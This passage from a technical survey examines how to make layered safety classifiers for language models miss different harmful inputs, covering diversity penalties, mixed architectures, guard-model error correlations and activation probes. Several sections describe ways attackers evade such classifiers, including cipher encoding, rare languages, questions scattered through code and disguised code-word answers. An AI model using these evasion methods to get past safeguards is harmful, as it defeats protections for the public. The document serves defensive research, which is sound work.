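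Lee and colleagues use a different penalty, because two classifiers can disagree on everything while relying on the same cue, if one simply reverses the other. They minimise the mutual information between the predictions:

mutual information = sum over a and b of P(a, b) × log( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

P(a, b) is the share of unlabelled inputs for which the first classifier predicts a and the second predicts b. The sum is zero when the predictions are statistically independent.

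In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, every waterbird in the training images appeared over water and every landbird over land. On the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy, the better of two independently trained networks reached 36.0%, and the better classifier from their method reached 82.4%. An earlier method based on gradients reached 33.4%, which supports the view that the improvement came from the unlabelled images. But Lee and colleagues used 16 extra labels to choose the better classifier and discarded the other, whereas a veto stack keeps both.

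### Why ordinary unlabelled inputs don't work

Some of the unlabelled inputs must contain only one of the two cues. In ordinary traffic, most inputs contain both cues or neither, and on those a second classifier can disagree with the first only by giving wrong answers. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often a misleading cue matched the true label in the unlabelled images. As the match rate approached 100%, both methods fell to chance accuracy.

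The best mixture also depends on the penalty. Pagliardini and colleagues' method worked best when the misleading cue always pointed to the wrong label, while Lee and colleagues' method worked best when the cue was unrelated to the label. Moving away from the best mixture lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and a developer has no obvious way to choose the mixture without knowing which misleading cues the first layer has learned. Using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Training more than two classifiers brought no meaningful improvement.

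In a veto stack, rewarding disagreement about harmless traffic produces false alarms, as with negative correlation learning. If the penalty of Pagliardini and colleagues succeeded completely on a sample of ordinary traffic, the stack would block every input in that sample. If two layers instead each flagged half the unlabelled inputs independently, the stack would still block 75% of them.

Mutual information also penalises accuracy when the unlabelled set mixes harmful and harmless inputs, because accurate layers' flags all correlate with the true label and therefore with each other. If one layer were perfect on a set that is half harmful, another layer's flags could be independent of the first's only if its accuracy were 50%. Without labels, the penalty can't measure independence among harmful inputs alone.

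Using only known attacks would avoid these problems, but the developer could instead label them as harmful and train both layers to catch them. The penalty is most useful for strange inputs whose harmfulness is unknown, if blocking all of them would be acceptable. Pagliardini and colleagues warn, however, that a poor choice of unlabelled data can introduce a new shortcut. For example, if the strange inputs have a distinctive format, the second classifier can learn to reverse its answer whenever it sees that format, without learning anything about harm.

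### Hard examples and synthetic inputs

Two later methods try to avoid collecting unusual inputs. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) applies the disagreement penalty to hard training examples, weighting each in proportion to the ensemble's current loss on it.

In theory, this penalty suits a veto stack better than negative correlation learning does. If two layers both give a harmful training example a score of 0.3, the penalty pushes both scores up, because a flag from either would create a disagreement. Once one score passes 0.5, the penalty pushes the other down, so only one layer flags the example. On a harmless example with two low scores, the penalty also pushes both up, but its weight is small if the layers already classify the example confidently.

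Rubinstein and colleagues trained five-member ensembles on ImageNet, changing only the last two layers of a shared pretrained network. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the averaged ensemble reached 43.0% accuracy, compared with 39.9% for different seeds and 37.8% for the original penalty with separate unlabelled images. However, rewarding disagreement can severely reduce the members' accuracy. The version that best detected corrupted images gave, on average, five different answers to each ordinary test image, so at most one of its five members could be right.

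Another option is to generate inputs in which the cues predict different labels. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues did this with an image generator in *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023). They trained it on simple shapes whose colour, size, orientation and form always predicted the same label, and it produced combinations absent from the training data. Without a penalty, all 100 networks relied on colour. With the three strongest penalties on the generated images, 21% to 25% relied mainly on something else, but average accuracy on ordinary held-out images fell from 100% to between 62% and 70%. The mildest penalty kept accuracy at 90%, but only 6% of the networks stopped relying on colour.

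A developer could similarly ask a language model to write requests that have either alarming words or dangerous intentions, but not both. If people labelled those requests, a classifier would learn the difference through ordinary training, without a penalty. The requests would be most useful as unlabelled data if there were too many to label or if annotators couldn't agree on the labels.

### Penalties against inputs that fool every member

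Some penalties aim at something close to what a veto stack needs, which is that an adversarial input (one altered to cause an error) should not fool every classifier at once. The best known of them came from work on images:

- ADP, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains the networks together and rewards them for spreading their remaining probability over different wrong classes. Wald and colleagues report that it improved both the ensemble's robustness to adversarial inputs and its accuracy on ordinary ones.
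- DVERGE, from 2020, trains each network to resist the weaknesses of the others. Its developers claimed that fewer adversarial inputs then transferred from one network to another.
- TRS, from 2021, penalises similar input gradients and also makes each network's output change more smoothly. Its developers argued that different gradients alone aren't enough to stop adversarial inputs from transferring.

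Later and stronger tests found considerably less robustness in some ensembles of this kind than the original evaluations had reported.

ADP is also of little use for a classifier that only distinguishes harmful from harmless. Each input has only one wrong class, so the networks can't favour different wrong classes. ADP could still apply to a classifier that sorts harm into many categories, but confusing one category of harm with another doesn't let the input through. DVERGE and TRS don't depend on the number of classes, but they assume small changes to an image, whereas an attacker trying to get past a text classifier can change the wording, language or format of the whole request.

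### Language models, adapters and probes

Most recent work on diversity penalties in language models has aims other than classification. *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025), for example, concerns false statements in generated text. *POETS* (2026) is the closest parallel to a stack of classifiers built on one language model. It trains several text-generating models that share most of their weights but have different LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights) at the last layer.

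Raising the adapters' rank from 16 to 256, which gives them more weights, consistently increased the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models. This suggests that classifiers with very small adapters may not be able to differ enough. However, greater divergence between generated texts doesn't imply that classifiers with similar adapters would miss different attacks.

The models in *POETS* also needed some variation in their data. During training, *POETS* weights each sampled response differently for each model, drawing the weights from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. About 37% of the weights are zero, so each model trains on a different part of the sample. Removing these random weights left the models much less diverse. If the same held for safety classifiers, larger adapters alone might not make them diverse enough, and the developer would have to give up some of the advantage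 of training every layer on all the data.

Adapters and probes on a shared model also face the limit noted earlier for classifiers that share part of their network. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that no penalty can make them use a feature the shared part has discarded.

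## Using different model architectures

A diversity penalty pushes apart classifiers that would otherwise learn much the same thing. A developer can instead build them on different architectures, which may lead them to learn different things from the start. An architecture is the plan of a model's computation, such as how it combines the words of an input, and is chosen before training sets any weights. Unlike a penalty, using different architectures doesn't reward any classifier for abandoning a correct answer.

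### What an architecture contributes

Many functions can fit the same labels, and a classifier's architecture affects which one training finds. A classifier that only counts words can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". A convolutional network combines evidence from short runs of neighbouring words. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can compare words directly however far apart they are. Mamba, an alternative architecture, processes text from left to right and carries forward a fixed-size summary. If an attacker hides one dangerous request in a very long document, a Mamba classifier might lose that information where a transformer would not.

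Under the difficulty model, a second architecture helps a veto stack if the inputs that are hard for the first are easier for the second.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model on the same 2,000 images and compared their errors on 500 others. The errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of simpler neural networks, decision-tree ensembles and logistic regression. This supports the idea that architecture matters, although the researchers did not tune the models for accuracy. A weak model makes many errors that a better one avoids, which can lower the correlation without making the weak model useful in a stack.

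Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models from several developers on the same labelled financial news. These models' errors correlated more widely than those of the image models. The researchers attribute this to the transformer design that all eight share. But the eight had probably also learned from much of the same text before fine-tuning, which could have the same effect.

### What else changes with the architecture

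When a developer adds a guard model (a language model trained to moderate content) from another company, the size, pretraining data and base model (the pretrained model that the company fine-tuned) usually change along with the architecture. But some of these may stay the same without the developer knowing.

Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems can share: training data, model lineage, training procedure and vendor, surrounding tools, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Switching vendors changes the training procedure and part of the lineage, but vendors typically pretrain on overlapping public text, so two models with different designs and makers may still have the same gaps.

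A developer choosing between finished models only needs to know their joint miss rate, whatever causes it. Someone building a second layer needs to know which changes are worth making, but few experiments test changes one at a time.

The case for mixing architectures usually rests on three premises:

1. Among the functions that fit the labels, different architectures lead training to different ones.
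2. This effect survives pretraining on vast amounts of text, so the finished classifiers really do behave differently.
3. They behave differently on the harmful inputs that one of them misses.

If all three premises hold, the second layer will catch a useful share of the first layer's misses. The image experiment supports the first premise. Most of the evidence on language models weakens the second, and hardly anyone has tested the third directly.

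Three studies offer relatively clean comparisons relevant to the second premise. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model (another design that reads from left to right), all trained from scratch. The models used the same web text, the same way of splitting it into tokens and the same six seeds, and had between 130 and 169 million parameters. The paper reports that they went through consistent phases of behaviour. *Towards Universality* (2024) compares the internal features of the same three designs and finds them largely alike. These features are patterns of activity that respond to particular properties of the text.

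*Physics of Language Models* (2026) controls for even more, including the training text and its order, the seed, and the network's depth and width. It notes that differences between carefully tuned architectures can nearly disappear in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. That finding is about overall performance, and none of the three studies counts shared mistakes.

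### How often language models share wrong answers

Several larger studies do count the mistakes that models share, but on general questions and other tasks unrelated to harm. They also compare existing models, which differ in other ways too, so the results don't isolate the effect of architecture.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. On average, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

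A regression on the first leaderboard estimates that this agreement is 6.6 percentage points higher when two models share a developer and 7.6 points higher when they share a base architecture. Two models of average accuracy with neither in common still agree on about 40% of their shared errors, three times the chance rate. The 7.6 points may not be due to architecture itself, because models listed under the same architecture are often fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

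More accurate models were also more alike. On the second leaderboard, raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation adds 13.5 points to their similarity, compared with 2.2 for having the same developer. Models from different companies can also make nearly the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

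This measure doesn't directly apply to safety classifiers. A safety verdict has only one wrong answer for each input, so two classifiers that both miss a harmful request always agree, however different they are. A veto stack depends on how often both are wrong on the same input.

A hiring simulation in the same study is closer to a veto stack. Language models ranked job applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. An applicant got no interview only if every firm passed them over, just as harm gets through a veto stack only if every layer misses it. With 20 firms using a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, whereas independent random choices would have left out only 0.3%. But some applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, and the models would have been right to agree about them.

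Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer when each answer is sampled from that model's predicted probabilities. The chance agreement is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. For yes-or-no decisions without probabilities, the measure reduces to the kappa that Wald and colleagues used for errors.

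Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, and more steeply among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for that step. Similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend.

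They also made one of the few comparisons that include a non-transformer language model. It covered the Mamba and transformer versions of Falcon3, which are the same size and come from the same developer, and two transformers from other companies.

| Pair | Similarity, base models | Similarity, instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
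| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Replacing the Falcon transformer with Falcon Mamba lowers the similarity to Llama and Mistral by 55% to 63% in all four comparisons. This suggests that architecture matters more than Goel and colleagues conclude. They say it may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, because the two Falcon models are relatively similar despite their different designs.

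Architecture may not have caused that drop. The researchers matched the accuracy of Llama and Mistral to that of Falcon Mamba, but they don't report doing so for the Falcon transformer, and more accurate models tend to look more alike. The similarity measure also depends on confidence. Two identical models that give each of ten answers a probability of 10% get a similarity of zero, so Falcon Mamba could look more distinctive merely because it is less certain.

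*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tests whether models that write differently also fail differently. Tieman and Markou collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. To compare two models, they measured how much smaller the responses became when a file-compression program compressed them together rather than separately, then removed the part of that difference that also appeared with scrambled text. Architecture was not a variable in the study.

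They then tested the models on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. For each pair of models, they took the cases where at least one was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer, corrected for chance. This measure suits a safety stack better than the one Kim and colleagues used, because for a yes-or-no verdict it would count how often both layers miss an input that at least one misses.

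Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The corrected rate of shared errors fell from 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 among those that wrote least alike. The rate barely changed with similarity of meaning, with values of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes. Choosing models that write differently may therefore help, but even the pairs that wrote least alike failed together more often than expected by chance.

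*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports φ itself for the errors of nine language-model judges on about 1,000 items. It averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 between pairs. The effective number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average φ)

which gives 2.18 for these k = 9 judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, where independence would predict less than one item in the whole set. If two safety layers each missed 10% of harmful inputs, the lowest of these correlations would give a joint miss rate of 2.4% and the highest 6.4%. A developer could therefore gain a lot by testing several pairs of models instead of assuming that any mixed pair will do.

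Model family is a poor guide to choosing a pair. Hossain and colleagues predicted before their experiment that judges from the same family would make more similar errors. On one dataset, the correlation was 0.19 higher within families, but the ten judges were equivalent to only 3.36 independent ones. They found that family did not simply explain the shared errors.

### Mixed committees of safety judges

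In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment on harmful text. They prompted six chat models from different families, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters, to label replies as harmful or safe. They then formed all 20 possible committees of three models, with a reply flagged as harmful when at least two of the three labelled it so. For comparison, they ran Llama-3.1-8B three times on each reply, with some randomness in its output, and applied the same rule.

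All the committees judged five language models' replies to 5,000 prompts. The reference labels came from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. Each table cell gives the median for the mixed committees, followed by the result for the Llama committee. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful.

| Model whose replies they judged | Precision | Harmful replies caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
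| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 52.5% / 43.6% | 43.6% / 49.6% | 3.5% / 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 28.7% / 23.6% | 41.4% / 51.4% | 4.7% / 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 8.6% / 8.9% | 21.6% / 30.6% | 2.9% / 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.1% / 32.8% | 49.5% / 37.9% | 10.8% / 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% / 34.0% | 68.2% / 36.6% | 12.9% / 4.8% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the two GLM models, where mixing architectures raised precision and lowered the false-alarm rate. They argue that this was not only because the mixed committees flagged less. But those committees also caught fewer harmful replies there, and in every row the committee that catches more harm raises more false alarms. Much of the difference could therefore come from how readily each committee flags replies, which moving a threshold would also change.

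The normal model used earlier for false-alarm budgets can also adjust for strictness, though only approximately, because the median for each column may come from a different committee. After this adjustment, the mixed committees distinguish harmful from harmless replies clearly better for Qwen3.5-9B, slightly better for GLM-4-9B-Chat and worse for the other three.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture either, because the six judges also differ in size, developer and training. The only uniform committee consists of Llama judges, so if Llama is better or worse than the average judge, that will also affect how its committee compares with the mixed ones. A test of mixing would also need committees of three Qwen judges, three Gemma judges and so on. And because the three Llama judges have identical weights, they probably share more errors than classifiers trained with different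 seeds, so their committee is easier to beat than the seed baseline.

The use of majority voting also limits what we can learn from the experiment about a veto stack. If only one judge catches a harmful reply, a majority vote lets it through but a veto blocks it. Suppose three judges each miss 50% of harmful replies and flag 5% of harmless ones.

| Committee | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged |
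|---|---|---|
| Judges with identical errors, either rule | 50% | 5% |
| Independent judges, majority vote | 50% | 0.7% |
| Independent judges, veto | 12.5% | 14.3% |

At this miss rate, independence between judges doesn't help a majority vote catch more harmful replies and only removes false alarms. If each judge missed 60% of harmful replies, independence would raise the majority vote's miss rate to 65%, while a veto would miss only 22%. The Llama committee missed between 49% and 69% of harmful replies, so these judges are weak enough for this difference to matter. Diverse judges could therefore have caught fewer harmful replies by majority vote, even if they would have caught many more with a veto.

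In one case from the study, phi-4 told a story in which girls humiliate a crying boy, and the reference model labelled the reply harmful. All three Llama judges passed it, but the Qwen and Gemma judges in a mixed committee flagged it. Adding either of them to Llama in a veto stack would have blocked the reply.

The same study also points to a drawback of a veto, which would block every reply that received a single flag. Chen and colleagues describe these replies as typically ambiguous or flagged in error by one judge, and the probability that a reply was harmful rose most sharply between one flag and two.

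### Shared misses among guard models

Direct measurements of how often different guard models miss the same harmful inputs are hard to find. Yang notes that the closest earlier study of a safeguard stack, by Alotaibi and Ahmed, included only one language-model judge among its seven safeguards. Yang's comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku judges, described earlier, measures shared misses between models from different companies. But these are general models prompted to judge an agent's actions, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

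*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares the verdicts of three guard models on language models' answers. Cohen's kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. These figures measure agreement on all answers, harmful or not, so they don't determine φ for misses.

The kappas give an idea of how many verdicts a second layer might change. On average, Llama Guard flagged 14% of answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. If those rates apply to the answers behind the kappas, adding Llama Guard to WildGuard in a veto stack would flag only about 2% more answers, and adding ShieldGemma would flag about 6% more. The study doesn't report how many of those extra flags would be correct.

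Guard models can differ noticeably in their false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, built on a language model that fills in hidden words instead of generating text from left to right. LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms on harmless prompts containing phrases typical of attacks, while Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite flagged more prompts as the number of such phrases grew. WildGuard correctly classified only 77% of another set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

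In a veto stack, LLaDA-Guard could not cancel the other layers' false alarms, but it would use little of the false-alarm budget itself. Both its base model and its training method differ from an ordinary classifier's, so the difference in false alarms may not come from the architecture.

Some attacks seem to be hard for guard models generally. *TRACE* reports that when attackers disguised their prompts with codes such as Base64 or a Caesar cipher, two otherwise strong guard models, YuFeng-XGuard-8B and PolyGuard-8B, judged the final replies with F1 scores of only 35% and 30%. These low scores suggest a shared weakness, but don't show whether both models failed on the same replies.

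Classifiers from several companies can also fail to cover the same whole categories of harm. *GrandGuard* (2026) tested five moderation systems from OpenAI and Meta on unsafe prompts about risks to elderly users. The best, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, caught 38% of them, and the next best, Llama Guard 3, caught 36%. Even if the two never caught the same prompt, together they would miss 26%. If their misses were independent, they would both miss 40%. All five systems together would still miss 17% if their misses were fully independent.

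This is most likely because the training data or policies behind these systems hardly cover such risks. A new architecture trained on the same labels would have the same gap, so labelled examples of this kind of harm would probably help more than a different design.

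## Giving each classifier a different view of the input

Classifiers with different architectures usually take the same text as input. A developer can also vary the input, giving one classifier the words of a request and another the protected model's activations as it processes those words. Researchers call each way of presenting an input a view. Every classifier can still learn from every labelled example, because the developer divides or transforms how each example is represented rather than splitting up the set of examples.

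### Feature subsets and two views

In *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests* (1998), Tin Kam Ho trained many decision trees on all the examples but let each tree use only a random subset of the features, often half of them. A feature that is misleading for some input can't affect the trees that don't use it. The method suits data with many partly redundant features, because a tree can then stay accurate with only half of them.

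A developer could do the same with probes by giving each one a different part of the protected model's activations. But if the parts contain much of the same information, the probes will probably make many of the same mistakes. Otherwise, each probe loses useful information. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe using every layer of the model missed about 1.4% of attacks, and that probes using fewer layers consistently did worse. Dividing the features can therefore reduce accuracy, just as dividing the training examples can.

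Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell studied features that fall naturally into two groups in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998). They classified university web pages using the words on each page as one view and the words in links pointing to it as the other. Their analysis assumes that either view is enough to determine the label, and that the views are independent given the label. For harmful inputs, the second assumption is

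P(v₁, v₂ | harmful) = P(v₁ | harmful) × P(v₂ | harmful)

where v₁ and v₂ are the two views. If each layer reads only its own view, the joint miss rate is then exactly m₁m₂ and φ is zero. This holds for any pair of classifiers, good or bad, even if they learned from the same labels. If the views are also independent for harmless inputs, the false alarms will be independent too, which uses up more of the false-alarm budget.

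Blum and Mitchell used the two views to let each classifier label new examples for the other. This is risky for a veto stack because if one classifier mislabels an example, the other can learn the same mistake.

Two views of a single request can rarely meet the independence condition. The text of a request determines its activations and usually its translation. If one view determines another, the two can be independent given the label only if the second view is the same for all harmful inputs and the same for all harmless ones. Such a view would either identify the label perfectly or provide no information about it.

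The condition is stricter than necessary for a veto stack. The layers' misses can be independent even when the views are not, as long as the inputs that are hard to judge in one view aren't unusually hard to judge in the other.

### Reading the same text in another form

Most language models read text as tokens, so an attacker who misspells a word or puts spaces between its letters can turn one familiar token into several unfamiliar ones. A classifier that reads individual characters still receives most of the original sequence, so it may catch a request that a token-based classifier misses. Reading characters is unlikely to help with a plainly worded request that describes a kind of harm missing from the training data.

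A layer can also read a paraphrase of the request, written in ordinary prose by another language model. Paraphrasing may remove strange strings and elaborate formatting, but it can also remove the evidence of harm, and the attacker can include instructions aimed at the paraphrasing model. The protected model still receives the original request, so both layers are judging the same request and the formula for the joint miss rate applies.

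A developer can use translation to create a second view of the input by translating each incoming request and giving one layer the translation and another the original. *CREST* (2025) instead uses translation to prepare training data. It groups 100 languages into clusters, picks one or two widely used languages from each, and machine-translates labelled safety data into the resulting 13 languages to train one classifier. This broadens the range of languages that classifier can handle, but it doesn't create a second view.

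### A harmful request in a rare language

Requests in languages that are rare in the training data are a good test of whether two views fail separately. Suppose 5% of harmful requests are in such languages, and two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests in common languages. Assume also that the layers' misses are independent within each language group. The table shows what happens if the rare languages are hard for both layers, or for only one.

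| Miss rates in rare languages | Overall joint miss rate | φ | Joint miss rate in rare languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for both layers | 2.0% | 0.20 | 36% |
| 60% for one layer, 5% for the other | 0.39% | 0 | 3% |

In the first row, the rare languages account for 5% of the harmful requests but almost 90% of the joint misses. In the second row, φ is zero although one layer is very weak in those languages. A stack therefore needs only one view that the language doesn't affect. Such a view matters even more against an attacker who deliberately writes in a rare language, because the rates in the last column then apply.

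Text classifiers often do badly on this test. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested five families of dedicated guard models, including Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, on African languages. Their average scores were at most 0.33 out of 1, while strong general-purpose models kept much of their English performance. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 10% of misinformation prompts in Igbo, compared with 30% to 50% or more in many other languages. Misinformation doesn't always fit the model's harm categories, which may explain the low rates overall but not the difference between languages.

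Activations might be less sensitive to language, because a multilingual model can represent the same meaning similarly in several languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested this on three models. It averaged the activations for harmful prompts in ten widely used languages, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and used the resulting direction to score prompts in other languages. In most languages, including several rare ones, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time.

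But harmful prompts scored lower in the rare languages, so a probe with a fixed threshold would miss more of them, even though it still ranked them above most harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold.

Their harmless prompts were clearly harmless, which made the task easier. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations. One test set paired harmful prompts with unrelated everyday instructions, and the other paired them with similarly worded harmless prompts. The table gives the chance that a probe on the Qwen2.5-7B model ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one.

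| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Similarly worded harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

In Amharic, the probe was only slightly better than guessing when the wording was similar. A second model gave much the same results. Poor translation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations had similar measured quality, but only Telugu showed a large drop.

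The two studies are compatible. Lowering a probe's threshold for a rare language can catch more harmful requests while letting most everyday requests through. It will also block many harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Part of the problem may be how the model splits words into tokens. In the prompts Balani and Panda used, Telugu took about eight tokens for each English word, and the number of tokens accounted for roughly half of the link between a language's rarity and the drop in performance. Hindi is an exception, with about five tokens per word but only a small drop. Nine languages are also too few to separate the causes. If token splitting matters, it could weaken both a probe and a token-based text classifier on the same requests. A layer that reads characters would avoid that shared weakness, but it would still need to learn the language.

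Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) report more pessimistic results in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They measured how far harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili shift a model's activations along the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in English. For most combinations of model and language, the shift was less than 10% of the English one. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 27%. These percentages are another reason not to reuse an English threshold, but they are not detection rates, because a small shift can still be enough to rank prompts correctly if the scores vary little.

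Choosing activations that vary little between languages may help. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) looks for layers where texts with the same meaning have similar activations, then trains a harm classifier on the activations from those layers. The classifier's accuracy averaged 86% across 53 natural languages and 73% across 20 ciphers.

A text classifier and an English-trained probe therefore tend to get worse in the same languages, which makes their misses positively correlated. These results don't measure how strong the correlation is, which would require testing both on the same harmful prompts. Guard models that work much better in English could plausibly read an English translation instead. But machine translation is often poor in rare languages too, and a literal translation can lose the meaning of a local euphemism.

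### The prompt and the whole exchange

A developer can also give one classifier the user's prompt and another the model's reply. Anthropic's earlier system did this, and Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that exploited the division. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful question through harmless material, such as a large body of code, and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. In an output obfuscation attack, the user asks the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings".

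These attacks violate Blum and Mitchell's other assumption, that either view alone is enough to determine the label. The disguised answer looks harmless without the prompt that explains the code words, and the scattered question looks harmless until the model puts it together. Two classifiers that make independent errors on ordinary requests can therefore both miss an attack that is visible only when the prompt and reply are read together.

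Anthropic replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which first judges the prompt alone, then checks the reply in context as the model writes it. The researchers compared this classifier on its own with the earlier pair of prompt and reply classifiers. Hired attackers looked for high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. They found 13 in 695,000 queries against the earlier pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate.

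Those counts are so small that if the two systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would still do at least this well about a quarter of the time. It also used a larger language model to read the replies than the earlier system did, and the two systems protected different Claude models. The mechanism gives a good reason to read the whole exchange, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of doing so.

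Adding a prompt classifier to an exchange classifier wouldn't give two separate views of the input, because the exchange classifier already receives the prompt along with the response.

### How the all-layer probe works

The most informative comparison of text with activations is also in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4, the model it was meant to protect. After each token t, the probe gives

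probability of harm = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is a list of the activations at that token from all the model's layers, W contains one learned weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway. The researchers estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

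The labels cover whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge an exchange while the model is still writing. If a harmful and a harmless exchange in the training data begin with the same words, an ordinary loss pushes the probe towards a score of 50% on that beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

The researchers made two changes to deal with this. First, they averaged the raw score (W · ψₜ + b) over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one unusual token could not trigger a flag. Second, they weighted each token's loss in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score, so the loss depends mostly on the tokens with the highest averaged scores. A low score on the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange then adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot. Each change lowered the success rate of attacks, and the two together worked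 best. In use, a running average replaces the 16-token window because it needs less memory.

The training exchanges were synthetic and were generated from written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe needed only about a quarter of them. Its training labels were probabilities from another classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, rather than the original yes-or-no labels.

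### The comparison with text classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two text classifiers that also read the whole exchange. The small one was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the extra-small one from an internal model about a third of that size. The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about weapons, all from attackers whose work was not used in training. A language model graded the replies for harmful detail, and an attack counted as blocked if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point.

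The researchers set each threshold so that the classifier, or the averaged pair, would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Matching refusal rates on WildChat doesn't equalise false alarms on every kind of traffic, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

The probe alone stopped more attacks than the extra-small classifier and almost as many as the small one. Averaging the probe with the small classifier helped more than averaging the two text classifiers. The probe's scores were also less rank-correlated with the small classifier's than the extra-small classifier's were.

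Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* concludes that the probe and the text classifier each detect things the other can't. The results make this plausible, but several features of the experiment weaken them as evidence about whether the two classifiers' misses are independent.

The first is the gap between rank correlation and shared misses, which is wide here. If the probe's 1.4% is a share of all 7,000 exchanges, the probe missed only about 100.

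The gain from averaging doesn't show whether the probe's errors are more independent either, because an average can flag an exchange that neither classifier would flag alone. The probe was also better than the extra-small classifier, so adding it to the small classifier should help more even if its errors were no more independent. A fairer comparison would pair the small classifier with another text classifier as strong as the probe.

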